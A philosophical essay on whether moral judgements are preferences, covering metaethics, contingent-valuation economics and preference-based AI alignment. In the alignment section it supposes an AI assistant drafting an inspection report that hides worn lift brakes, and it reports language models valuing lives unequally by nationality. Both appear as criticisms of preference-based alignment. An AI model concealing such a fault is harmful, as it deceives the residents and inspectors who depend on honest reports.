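Attitudes about other attitudes, like the second-order desires that Frankfurt described, show how much a person cares without showing that she cares morally, so they don't by themselves identify a moral attitude. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn describes a staircase of attitudes. At the bottom, a person merely dislikes something. Higher up, she is angry with those who do it, wants other people to share her anger, and thinks badly of them if they don't. Ana's refusal is well above her taste in ice cream on this staircase, but Lena is near the top as well.

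On Allan Gibbard's more specific view, to think that the client acted wrongly is to plan to resent him for what he did, and to plan to feel guilty if one were ever in his place. A person makes the plan to resent him from an impartial standpoint, fully engaged with everyone involved. His view excludes Lena, who might expect a cellist to be embarrassed but not to feel guilty. It also explains why someone who says "please don't, but I won't hold it against you if you do" doesn't seem to think the act would be wrong.

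But Gibbard's account also excludes people who do seem to make moral judgements. Björnsson and McPherson, building on work by David Merli, imagine a society much like ours that responds to wrongdoing with contempt and shame instead of resentment and guilt. These people condemn roughly the same acts as we do and have the same arguments about hard cases. Most of us would translate their word for such acts as "wrong". In another imagined society, people plan to prevent acts they judge wrong but have no special interest in punishing anyone. They seem to disagree with us only about how to deal with wrongdoers. Several philosophers in our own society also reject guilt and resentment but still think some acts are wrong.

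If we loosen Gibbard's account to include contempt and shame, it covers Lena again, since she feels contempt. Blackburn accepts a loose account. He thinks people can express an ethical outlook in many ways, including disdain and colourless administrative rules, because human emotions take so many forms. That seems true, but he then needs another way to say which cases of disdain are moral.

### Testing a functional account on Lena

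Björnsson and McPherson give up looking for a single attitude. They describe five features of a typical judgement that something is wrong:

- The person is averse to the act.
- She accepts the judgement on reflection, so it is more than a feeling that comes over her.
- She will argue with people who reject it, and treats her reasons as reasons for them too.
- She bases it on the belief that someone intentionally harmed or endangered others, or overstepped a boundary that helps people cooperate.
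- She is disposed to *social hostility* towards wrongdoers, which can mean anything from withholding small kindnesses to violence, and often towards people who excuse them.

They think these features occur together because people who depend on cooperation need to discourage threats to it. Hostility does this, but it is risky for anyone who shows it alone, so it helps if others are ready to join in. That requires agreement about which acts deserve hostility, which people reach partly by arguing. Someone who shows guilt gives others less reason to be hostile and more reason to trust her next time.

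The same purpose explains why we are generous about who counts as making moral judgements. If moral argument serves to bring people into line with each other, it is worth arguing with anyone who might respond, including people who lack one or two of the features. We become less willing to do this as people become less like us. Philippa Foot imagined a man who thinks it uniquely good to clasp his hands three times a day and connects this with no further purpose. We hesitate to call his view moral, and it is hard to know what we could say to change his mind.

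Lena is averse to vibrato, accepts her judgement on reflection, argues about it and is hostile to those who disagree. She has four of the five features, as many as the society that only prevents wrongdoing, but nearly everyone would say that her judgement is about music. A theory that merely counted features would wrongly classify it as moral.

Björnsson and McPherson can answer in two ways. They give the grounds of a judgement more weight than its other features, because the grounds determine which arguments could change it. Lena bases her judgement on how the music sounds, so telling her that vibrato harms nobody would make no difference. They also suggest that we are less willing to call an attitude moral when another description fits it better, and "aesthetic judgement" fits hers very well. Her judgement is then correctly classed as aesthetic rather than moral, but the classification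 now depends mostly on the beliefs behind her attitude. Björnsson and McPherson admit that some judgements may count as moral because of their grounds, without any distinctive attitude. They still call their theory a form of expressivism (or "non-cognitivism", the broader term they use), because they use the practical purpose of moral talk to explain why those grounds matter.

The gang member who goes to prison rather than name his friends is harder to classify. He has all five features, except that the harm he cares about is harm to the gang and he doesn't expect outsiders to agree with him. Björnsson and McPherson call judgements like his "quasi-moral". Hesitating to call them moral seems right, and Björnsson and McPherson can explain the hesitation, since outsiders have little reason to join in his hostility and he has little reason to argue with them.

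Suppose next that Ana becomes severely depressed. She still says that signing false certificates is wrong, but she no longer feels any aversion to it or anger at people who do it. Björnsson and McPherson compare such people to a wrecked car, which we still call a car because of what it was built to do. By contrast, if a whole society had always classified acts as "wrong" only out of curiosity, and had never cared about avoiding them, we would doubt that its members meant what we mean by the word.

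This theory is the best answer to the moral attitude problem so far. It describes, in psychological terms, how moral judgements differ from tastes in something other than strength, and it allows for borderline cases. But it won't fully satisfy the critics of preference. An inspector who read the theory could accept that her hostility to false certificates helps people cooperate, and still wonder whether she was right to refuse one that nobody would ever read. To answer her, we would have to make a moral judgement that doesn't follow from the theory.

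Expressivists also have to explain moral words in sentences that don't express disapproval. Someone who says "if signing is wrong, then asking Ana to sign is wrong" needn't disapprove of anything. But if they then decide that signing is wrong, it follows that asking Ana to sign is wrong. The difficulty of explaining this is called the *Frege–Geach problem*. Björnsson and McPherson try to explain only when two people's judgements are about the same thing. They set aside how one person's judgements fit together logically, which other expressivists have tried to explain.

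Kripke's puzzle also arises here. Gibbard has extended his approach from judgments about what is right to what people mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, expressivists about meaning may use facts about dispositions but can't assume that these are already facts about what people mean or intend. This restriction is awkward for Gibbard because a plan to feel guilty about signing is itself a state of mind about something.

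### Moore's open question

We might avoid these problems if "wrong" stood for a natural fact. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore offered a test for such proposals. Nobody who understands the words can seriously ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. But if someone proposes that "good" means "what we desire to desire", we can agree that we desire to desire something and still ask, without confusion, whether it is good. Moore thought we could ask the same question about every natural property, and concluded that goodness isn't a natural property.

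Preferences easily fail the test, because Ana can say "I prefer to refuse, taking everything into account, but is that right?" She could ask the same question about the ranking she would have if she knew all the facts.

The usual reply is that Moore's test detects a difference in meaning, and two words with different meanings can still stand for the same thing. For example, water has always been H₂O, but people needed chemistry to find that out, and before then they could sensibly ask whether it was.

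In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton used this reply to defend a theory that starts from preferences. He describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. If Lonnie knew everything about his condition, he would want his actual self to want clear liquids. Railton identifies what is good for Lonnie with what this fully informed self would want for him. He counts an act as right, roughly, if it would be rational from a point of view that has all the relevant information and counts everyone's interests equally. On this theory, when Ana asks whether signing is right, she is asking about a natural fact, although she couldn't learn this just by thinking about the word "right".

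Frank Jackson's argument in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998) is more abstract:

1. Two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If signing is wrong in one building and permissible in another, there must be some further difference, for example in the brakes.
2. We could therefore in principle write down, without using moral words, a complete description of every possible situation in which an act is wrong. The list might be infinite.
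3. The list and the word "wrong" would apply to exactly the same acts in every possible situation.
4. If two descriptions apply to the same things in every possible situation, they describe the same property.
5. Wrongness is therefore the property that the list describes.

Many philosophers reject the fourth step. A triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, but having equal sides and having equal angles look like different properties. Jackson thinks they are one property under two descriptions.

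Even if Jackson is right about this, his list has the same limitation as the rankings that fit any moral theory, because we can't tell which list describes wrongness until we know which acts are wrong. His argument, if it works, shows that moral facts are nothing over and above natural ones, but it doesn't help anyone state a moral commitment in natural terms.

### Parfit on natural facts and reasons

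Derek Parfit thought that naturalists had missed what is special about reasons. In *On What Matters* (2011), he imagines someone in a burning hotel who can save his life only by jumping into a canal. It is a natural fact that jumping would save him, and another that he would choose to jump after careful thought. Parfit agrees that natural facts can give people reasons, as the worn brakes give Ana a reason to refuse. But he denies that the claim that they give her a reason could be just another way of stating a fact about brakes or about what anyone would choose.

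Parfit answered the comparison with water by using the example of heat. Before anyone knew what heat was, the word already meant something like "whatever it is that melts solids and makes us feel hot". This left a gap, which physicists filled with the movement of molecules. Parfit thought that words like "ought" leave no such gap. He also argued that naturalism would make some important claims trivial. If "you ought to jump" meant only that jumping would best fulfil your informed desires, then someone who had already told you that it would do so could add nothing by saying that you ought to jump.

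A naturalist can reply that "ought" adds something because using the word directs people's attention to a natural fact in a way that makes them ready to act. This explains why a sentence containing "ought" isn't pointless, but Parfit would say that it explains the wrong thing, because a person can be ready to act without having a reason to. At this stage, neither side has an argument that should force the other to give up its view.

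The dispute is clearer if we distinguish between kinds of reasons. *The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons* (Sobel 2019) defends what Sobel calls the Modest Claim, that in matters of taste, what a person likes helps explain what she has reason to choose. A woman who loves a certain whisky has a reason to order it because she loves it. A surprising number of philosophers deny even this. One of their arguments is that desires are arbitrary, since a person could have started out with quite different ones.

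Sobel traces some of this suspicion to Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. God's approval couldn't make it right to torture babies, because something about torture deserves condemnation. But liking can sometimes create a reason. No flavour of ice cream deserves to be everyone's favourite, so Ana's liking can determine which one she has reason to pick.

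This explains the contrast between strawberry and the certificate better than any difference in strength does. Ana's preference for strawberry gives her a reason to order it, whereas she prefers to refuse the client because she already has a reason to refuse. A ranking puts both choices in the same form and doesn't show whether the preference explains the reason or the reason explains the preference. Some philosophers think that *all* reasons depend on what people care about, so they would have to say that Ana's reason to refuse also comes from her preference. Sobel doesn't rule this out, but acknowledges that many people are confident that everyone has a reason to be decent, whatever they care about.

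### Whether people with opposed preferences disagree

All these views must account for moral disagreement. Ana tells the client that signing would be wrong, and he says that it wouldn't. If "wrong" reports the speaker's own preferences, she has said that she is against signing, and he has said that he isn't. Both statements are true, and they don't contradict each other, just as one person's "I like strawberry" doesn't contradict another's "I don't". Moore used this argument in *Ethics* (1912) against people who thought that moral judgements report the speaker's feelings.

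Ayer avoided the argument because he didn't think that moral judgements report anything. He also denied that people ever really argue about values. When they seem to, he thought, they are arguing about the facts. This fits much of Ana's conversation with the client, who keeps telling her that the brakes will hold. But suppose an independent test convinces him that they won't, and he still thinks it is fine to sign. Most people would say that the disagreement is now more serious.

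C. L. Stevenson gave expressivists a better answer. If Marc wants to go out for dinner with Ana and she wants to stay at home with him, they disagree about what to do, although neither has said anything false. Stevenson called this *disagreement in attitude*. Ana and the client can disagree in the same way, because they can't both get what they want.

The answer shows that opposed preferences can amount to a disagreement, but not every clash of preferences is moral. Fans of rival football clubs, for example, can't both get what they want. So the expressivist still has to say which clashes are moral, and her answer depends on how well she has solved the moral attitude problem.

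Naturalists have difficulties with the test as well. In the 1950s, R. M. Hare imagined missionaries who meet a tribe of cannibals. The cannibals use their word "good" to commend things, as we do, but they commend violence and cruelty. Hare thought the missionaries should translate the word as "good" and conclude that the cannibals disagree with them. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons have updated the story with two planets where people use "wrong" in the same practical way but apply it by different standards, which might be the consequences of acts on one planet and a set of duties on the other. Visitors from the two planets would seem to disagree about what is wrong, but if "wrong" stands for whichever natural property guides its use, they would be talking about different things, like two people who use "bank" to mean a riverside and a building.

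A naturalist can answer, as Janice Dowell did in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* (2016), that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about how to interpret languages that nobody speaks. This caution is reasonable, but similar cases occur among actual speakers. Björnsson (2015), in *Moralisk oenighet utan metaetisk absolutism*, mentions libertarians and consequentialists, who apply moral words to systematically different things and justify this in fundamentally different ways. Anyone who thinks that these words stand for the same property no matter who uses them has to explain how that is possible. A relativist, who thinks that they stand for different properties, has to explain instead why the two groups seem to disagree.

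Björnsson and McPherson think their theory handles all these cases, because it doesn't require people to agree on standards. On their view, we treat someone as disagreeing with us about right and wrong if her judgements are similar enough to ours for moral argument to have a chance of bringing us together. They doubt that anyone who believes in a single set of moral facts can explain our tolerance equally well. If we used moral words mainly to keep track of facts, we would care a lot about whether two people were tracking the same facts.

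Realists like Parfit have the simplest account of what Ana and the client are doing, which is that the two contradict each other and at most one of them is right. Realists find it harder to explain why intelligent people go on disagreeing. Parfit thought it would count strongly against his view if people still disagreed deeply in ideal conditions, knowing all the relevant facts and free from distortion. He hoped they wouldn't, but nobody can put people in those conditions to find out.

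Michael Smith tried to combine the advantages of both sides by analysing moral judgements as judgements about what fully rational versions of ourselves would want us to do. If all such versions would want the same thing, then Ana and the client disagree about a fact that a rational person would care about. Suikkanen (2024), in *How to Dissolve the Moral Problem*, argues that this proposal still doesn't explain how moral judgements can be both objective and practical. One worry is that the client's fully rational self might start from quite different desires than Ana's and never come to want the same thing.

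Recent experiments suggest that the test may prove less than both sides have assumed. In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Semantics* (2018), Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe describe moral conflicts in which people tend to say that two speakers disagree, but deny that at least one of them must be saying something incorrect. If so, we can't infer that Ana's and the client's claims contradict each other just because the two disagree. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell had argued in 2013 that some disagreements are really about how to use a word. Two inspectors might agree exactly how worn a brake is but disagree about whether to call it "safe", and their argument would matter because lifts they call safe stay open.

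These results help relativists and expressivists, since they no longer have to show that one speaker is mistaken. They are less helpful to someone who thinks that "wrong" simply reports a preference, because people who report different preferences needn't disagree in any sense. If Marc says he likes vanilla and Ana says she likes strawberry, they have nothing to negotiate.

The opposing theories have also moved closer together. Blackburn calls his approach *quasi-realism* because he tries to show that an expressivist can say most of what a realist says. For example, an expressivist can say it is true that signing is wrong, and that it would be wrong even if nobody minded. Björnsson observes in *Quasi-Realism, Absolutism, and Judgment-Internal Correctness Conditions* that success would undermine the traditional way of telling the two sides apart. In the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017),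 Parfit argued that he no longer deeply disagreed with either Railton or Gibbard, each of whom had suggested ways to combine his view with Parfit's.

None of these philosophers thinks that Ana is describing her own ranking when she tells the client that signing is wrong. The client could agree that she has that ranking, and add that his is different, without answering her objection to signing.

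## Welfare economics and AI alignment, where preferences stand for values

The survival of a marsh has no market price, so economists who want to know how much people value it have to ask them. Engineers who train AI systems have a similar problem, because they have no complete list of human values to build in. Both groups collect people's preferences and use them as data about values. A preference in the broad sense can be a taste, a moral judgement or a mixture of the two, so it matters which they have collected.

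### How a survey produces a price

In a *contingent-valuation survey*, people state what they would pay for something that has no market price. Suppose a developer wants to drain a marsh outside Ana's city, and the city could stop him by buying the land. Interviewers describe the marsh, the city's plan to buy it and a one-off tax to fund the purchase. They randomly assign each household one of four tax amounts and ask whether it would vote for the plan at that amount.

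| Tax per household | Share voting for the plan |
|---|---|
| 10 euros | 70 per cent |
| 30 euros | 50 per cent |
| 60 euros | 30 per cent |
| 120 euros | 10 per cent |

If everyone who would pay a higher tax would also pay a lower one, then 20 per cent of households would pay 10 euros but not 30, another 20 per cent would pay 30 but not 60, and so on. Counting each household at the highest listed amount it would accept gives an average of

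0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 120 = 32 euros.

By this method, the marsh is worth at least 3.2 million euros to 100,000 households, and the city can compare that figure with the price of the land.

Real surveys have had large consequences. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in March 1989, the state of Alaska paid for a survey of the American public. Carson (2012), who worked on it, reports that it estimated people would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill, and that Exxon settled for roughly that amount. The figure is based on *passive use*, the value people place on a coast they may never visit. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* notes that federal rules for recovering damages under the Superfund clean-up programme explicitly recognise this survey method.

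### Consumers and citizens

In *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* (1981), the philosopher Mark Sagoff objects to settling public questions by what people would pay. He describes a conference in Lewiston, New York, where the government had buried radioactive waste from the Manhattan Project. Parents there were terrified by cases of leukaemia among local children. One speaker suggested that if the parents knew the facts and could decide in a free market, they would choose to live near the site. But the parents wanted to know whether anyone was entitled to impose the risk on them, not what it was worth to them.

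Sagoff thinks that people act as consumers to get what they want for themselves, and as citizens to achieve what they think is right for the community. He offers his own behavior as evidence that the two roles conflict. He buys drinks in disposable bottles but urges his state senator to ban them, and he once got a corrupt judge to fix some traffic tickets, then helped to vote the judge out of office.

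Sagoff's bottle example is weak evidence for two separate rankings. He may think it best if everyone returns bottles, but know that his own bottles make almost no difference. He can then buy disposables and support a ban without inconsistency, just as someone in a prisoner's dilemma can keep her money and still vote for a rule that makes both players cooperate.

Sagoff's argument about reasons is better. A cost-benefit analyst defends with arguments his belief that policy ought to be efficient, and nobody asks how much he would pay for it to be true. But when Ana says that the city ought to save the marsh, the analyst asks how much she would pay. Sagoff thinks this treats her judgement as a want, when she is owed an answer to her reasons. He would let markets decide whether pens have black or blue ink, but the claim that three is the square root of six would be false however much anyone paid.

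This is persuasive if someone treats the 3.2 million euros as settling whether the marsh ought to survive. But the city also has to decide how much to spend on marshes and lifts, and good reasons for both don't settle the amounts. Sagoff would leave this to legislators, who debate and then vote. Votes don't measure the quality of reasons either. But debate gives people a chance to change each other's minds, and a rich person's vote counts no more than a poor person's.

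Sagoff's later essay *Environmental Economics* presents a dilemma for economists, who treat the satisfaction of preferences as a measure of welfare. If they count moral commitments as preferences, the measure no longer tracks how well off people are, since Ana may want the marsh saved without expecting to benefit. If they exclude commitments, they ignore most of what people say when they argue about the environment. This is a case of Sen's complaint that economists use one ranking for several purposes.

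An economist can avoid this problem by reporting only that households would give up 3.2 million euros to save the marsh, without inferring that saving it would make them better off by that amount. But she then needs another argument that the city should spend the money.

### What the answers measure

In *Valuing public goods* (1992), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch suggested that people who say what they would pay for a public good are buying moral satisfaction rather than putting a price on the good. Their evidence came from *embedding effects*, in which the value people give a thing depends on whether they consider it alone or as part of something larger. Suppose Ana would pay 30 euros to save one marsh and 32 euros to save ten. She can't be valuing each marsh at 30 euros, but she might be paying to feel that she has helped, and saving one marsh gives her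 almost as much of that feeling as saving ten.

A study of 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum seems to support this. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) report in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions* that the visitors considered some of 37 public issues, such as pollution that threatened the peregrine falcon. Some said how much they would pay towards a solution, and others rated how satisfying it would be to contribute. The two groups ranked the issues similarly, with a correlation of 0.84. But willingness to pay had the same correlation with a third group's political support for the solutions, so the figures don't show that people were paying for satisfaction in particular.

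Kahneman and colleagues conclude more broadly that all these answers express an *attitude*, a favourable or unfavourable feeling of some intensity, and that people use euros or dollars as another rating scale. They found something similar when 899 people eligible for jury service considered companies whose products had injured someone. The cases that provoked the most outrage also tended to attract the largest punitive damages, with a correlation of 0.80. Jurors spend the company's money and buy nothing for themselves, so this similarity suggests that people can express moral feeling as a sum of money without buying satisfaction.

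Others have also questioned the original explanation. Nickerson (1995) re-examined the argument in *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction*. Baron (1996) reports 11 experiments whose results generally didn't fit the idea that people get a warm glow from taking part. The results fitted better with the idea that people attend to the kind of good and neglect its quantity. Even if people do expect satisfaction, Hume's point about the son and his father applies, because saving a marsh satisfies only someone who already cares about it.

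The insensitivity to quantity is a serious problem whatever causes it. If Ana would pay 30 euros for one marsh and 32 for ten, the survey's value per marsh is either 30 euros or 3.20, depending on how many marshes the interviewer mentions. Even sincere attitudes may not supply the number that a cost-benefit analysis needs.

### People who refuse to name a price

Some people won't answer the question the way the economist intends. Suppose 80 people offer an average of 40 euros each for the marsh, and 20 write "0". If the economist counts the zeros, the average is 32 euros. But some of the 20 may have written "0" because they think the developer has no right to destroy the marsh and they shouldn't have to buy him off. Economists often call these *protest responses* and leave them out. If all 20 were protests, this would raise the average to 40 euros, as if the protesters valued the marsh as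 much as everybody else.

Neither figure measures what the protesters think. Asking how much money they would accept to let the developer drain the marsh may not help, because some would refuse any sum. Treating even one refusal as a demand for an infinite amount would make the total infinite and give that protester a veto over everyone else. A protester may rank the marsh above any amount of money, but she may also think money is the wrong thing to discuss.

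The economist has to ask why a person wrote a zero before deciding how to treat it. Ana's neighbour writes "0" because he doesn't care about marshes, while Ana writes it because she thinks the developer should give way without payment. A method that used only the numbers would count them both as indifferent.

### Preferences that do not count

Welfare economists also have to decide whether to count preferences that nobody ought to satisfy. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that its members hate even knowing that a small minority lives among them. Suppose the minority has ten members, who would each lose 1,000 units of utility if they were expelled, while each member of the majority would gain one unit. Expulsion would then increase total utility if the majority had more than 10,000 members.

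R. M. Hare replied that real cases with such figures are too unlikely to test a moral theory. Chang (2000) answers in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that the preferences needn't be unusually intense, since enough people with mild prejudices will outweigh any given amount of suffering. He adds that racist preferences might decide the outcome in some ordinary cases, such as a close decision about immigration.

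John Harsanyi's solution was to leave out *antisocial* preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought that our moral obligations to other people rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. The malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but we exclude the part of his personality that wants to hurt people.

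Ronald Dworkin distinguished *personal* preferences, about what a person herself will enjoy, from *external* preferences, about what other people should get. A white applicant to a law school may support segregation because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin would count only personal preferences because otherwise, he argued, what a person gets would depend partly on how much others like or respect her.

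Dworkin first called including external preferences "double counting". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving them out is undercounting, because it ignores some of what people want. Chang sides with Hart, since we would call it double counting only if we had already decided that these preferences shouldn't count. Chang thinks Dworkin's argument from equality is better. Utilitarians count preferences because they believe everyone matters equally, so they have a reason to reject a Nazi's preference that Jews should get less because they are Jews.

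Anyone who accepts this argument concedes a great deal, because it bases the authority of preferences on a principle of equal concern that doesn't depend on how many people prefer it. Dworkin would exclude racist preferences even if nine people in ten wanted them to count. Chang accepts that the resulting theory is no longer *welfarist*, meaning that it no longer judges situations only by how much utility each person has. Where the utility comes from also matters.

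Excluding a sadist's preference differs from correcting a mistaken one. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, considers Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly believes that it will cure him. If he knew the facts, he would want medicine A, so Harsanyi counts his *informed* preference for A. This corrects Ron's preference by the standard of his own aims. But a sadist can be fully informed about what he would do to his victim and want to do it because it hurts. To exclude his preference, we have to judge it by a standard that he may not share.

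Dworkin's filter also removes preferences that most people admire. Ana doesn't live in the building with the faulty lift, so her wish that its residents be safe is an external preference. Leaving it out may do little harm, because the residents' own wish to be safe still counts. The marsh is a harder case. Chang notes that some economists would leave ethical and altruistic values out of cost-benefit analysis, and money offered in the survey for the sake of the herons would then not count.

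Chang's compromise is to count people's moral preferences about their own lives but not those about how others should live. A keen recycler's satisfaction in recycling would count, but not her wish that her neighbours recycle. This protects people from moralistic neighbours. But Sagoff wanted the social count to treat a citizen's judgement as a judgement, and under this compromise it can't.

### Preferences as training data

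*AI alignment* is the attempt to make AI systems act reliably according to human values. A common method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and engineers fit a *reward function* that gives higher scores to the answers people chose. The engineers then train the model to produce answers that score highly.

The scores usually depend on an assumption called *Boltzmann rationality*, which allows for the fact that people don't always choose what they prefer. If U is the score and β measures how reliably people choose the higher-scoring option, the probability of choosing x over y is

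P(x) = e^(βU(x)) / (e^(βU(x)) + e^(βU(y))).

Suppose β is 1. If people choose a friendly answer over a curt one 99 times in 100, the gap between the two scores is ln 99, or about 4.6. If only three choices in four favour an answer that admits a lift is unsafe over one that conceals it, the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. The gap is larger for friendliness because people choose more consistently there, even though safety matters more, so the fitted scores can't be read as moral weights.

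Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise a group of assumptions behind such methods, which they call *preferentist*:

- People act, at least roughly, to maximise a utility function that represents their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and engineers should design and analyse AI systems by this standard.
- A system that serves one person should satisfy her preferences.
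- A system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main objection to the first assumption is that people construct preferences from reasons and values. A person may pick one answer over another because it is honest or because it is short. If the honest answers in the training data are also the short ones, a reward function that favours shortness will predict her choices perfectly. It will fail when an honest answer has to be long, much as the formula for cinema seats failed in a wider cinema. They therefore want systems to learn the meaning of concepts such as honesty, as well as what people choose.

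They also doubt that one scale can represent values that people can't or won't trade off, and suggest using several scales or a ranking with gaps. Choice by itself also doesn't reveal how well someone is choosing. If we reverse the sign of both β and U in the formula, every probability stays the same, so a person who tends to choose what she likes best looks exactly like one with the opposite tastes who tends to choose what she likes least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations doesn't remove this kind of ambiguity.

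The other assumptions raise the problem of objectionable preferences again. Expected utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. Suppose Ana's client asks an AI assistant to draft an inspection report that leaves out the worn brakes. A system that only satisfied his preferences would write it, and adding up everyone's preferences would protect the residents only if their preferences outweighed his.

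### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with *normative standards* suited to its social role. A narrow tool should meet the standards of its task, and a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant rather than do whatever its user prefers. They want the people affected to negotiate these standards, which they expect to differ between systems. A good assistant to an engineer presumably wouldn't help her conceal a dangerous fault, although it might follow her taste in typefaces.

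This fits the contrast between strawberry and the certificate much better, and it also changes what developers ask people. A rater who compares two drafts may report which she likes, which is more honest, or which is better all things considered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current methods confuse judgements about a particular norm with total preferences. Asking "Which of these should an engineer's assistant write?" instead of "Which do you like?" encourages people to answer as Sagoff's citizens rather than as consumers.

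A defender of preferences could reply that the answers to both questions are preferences in the broad sense, so the proposal is only a plan for collecting better data. This is partly right, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't want to ignore preferences, but they deny that preferences are basic. If the people negotiating a standard agreed to let assistants conceal faults from tenants, someone could still object that the tenants should have been included in the negotiations. As with Anderson's question "What should we do?", the procedure doesn't determine who belongs to the group.

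Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, points out that nurses may focus on holistic care and physicians on accurate diagnosis, though both accept the same principles of medical ethics. Pooling their preferences could hide differences that matter for an AI system used in a hospital. Li also describes a 2025 proposal by Joe Edelman and colleagues to align systems with *thick* values instead of preferences. A thick value includes an account of why it deserves to be a norm. They argue that relying on people's choices alone could turn the effects of addiction or manipulation into a norm, whereas others can examine the account that comes with a thick value.

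Li warns that participation burdens communities with the work of stating their values, and that those with weak institutions may do it less well. The groups that most need protection from other people's preferences could then have the least influence over the standards.

### A utility scale for a language model

Researchers have also measured the preferences of language models themselves. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes, and fitted a single utility scale to each model's answers. The fit was better for larger models. They also used the scales to calculate how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another, and found some very unequal rates.

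This result could be a useful warning. Few developers would want a model that ranked people's lives by nationality, and they might not have discovered such a pattern by reading its answers one at a time. The result also suggests that the choices of large models are more orderly than random responses.

But utility functions also fit the choices of the spiteful students in Andreoni and Miller's experiments. A good fit doesn't show whether a model's ranking of two outcomes comes from a principle, a pattern in its training text or the wording of the question. Forced choices also prevent the model from answering that two outcomes can't be compared, or that nobody should make the trade. Like the economist with the protesters' zeros, a researcher would need evidence besides the numbers to interpret them.

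Some evidence suggests that wording can matter a great deal. Li reports a 2025 study by Khan and colleagues, who tested surveys meant to reveal the cultural values of language models. The surveys failed tests of whether their results were stable and predicted answers to other questions, and apparent values were sometimes a product of how researchers had designed the evaluation. In a 2024 study by Rozen and colleagues, models displayed a coherent structure of values only when the prompt gave them a personality. These studies don't refute the utility scales, because they used different tests from Mazeika and colleagues, but they give researchers a reason to reword the questions and to check whether a model that favours honesty in a questionnaire also reports a fault when drafting an inspection report.

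### Why both fields keep using preferences

Preference data are still used despite much criticism, partly because the alternatives are harder to use. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, acknowledges that preferences carry detailed information about people's circumstances and apply in almost every area of life. They also combine morality, prudence and whims in a form that others can compare, and people can express them without being eloquent or introspective.

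Edelman's alternative is to ask what people pay attention to when they choose, and whether they consider it part of living well or only a means to something else. Janet, for example, takes a soul-crushing job because she has no other way to feed her children. Her choice reveals little about the work she values, but an interview might reveal much more. Edelman admits that such answers take more introspection and are harder to verify. It would also be hard for a city to interview 100,000 households this way about a marsh.

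Relying on preferences also gives people some protection against experts imposing their own values. Kopp, in *Environmental Economics*, a reply to Sagoff, suggests that economists and philosophers could agree on a list of things that contribute to well-being. They disagree about how to weight them, because economists don't want to impose weights on other people. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, know the problems with the surveys well but still see a need for monetary assessments. Without one, a court might award nothing for damage to a coast that few people visit.

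This is a good defence of preferences as evidence, but experts still have to make value judgements. Economists decide which zero valuations count as protests, and AI developers decide whom to ask and what to ask them. Preference data can, however, conflict with the views of the people who collect them. If Ana's city let a committee of ecologists set the marsh's value, the committee might never learn that most households thought the money should go to repairing lifts.
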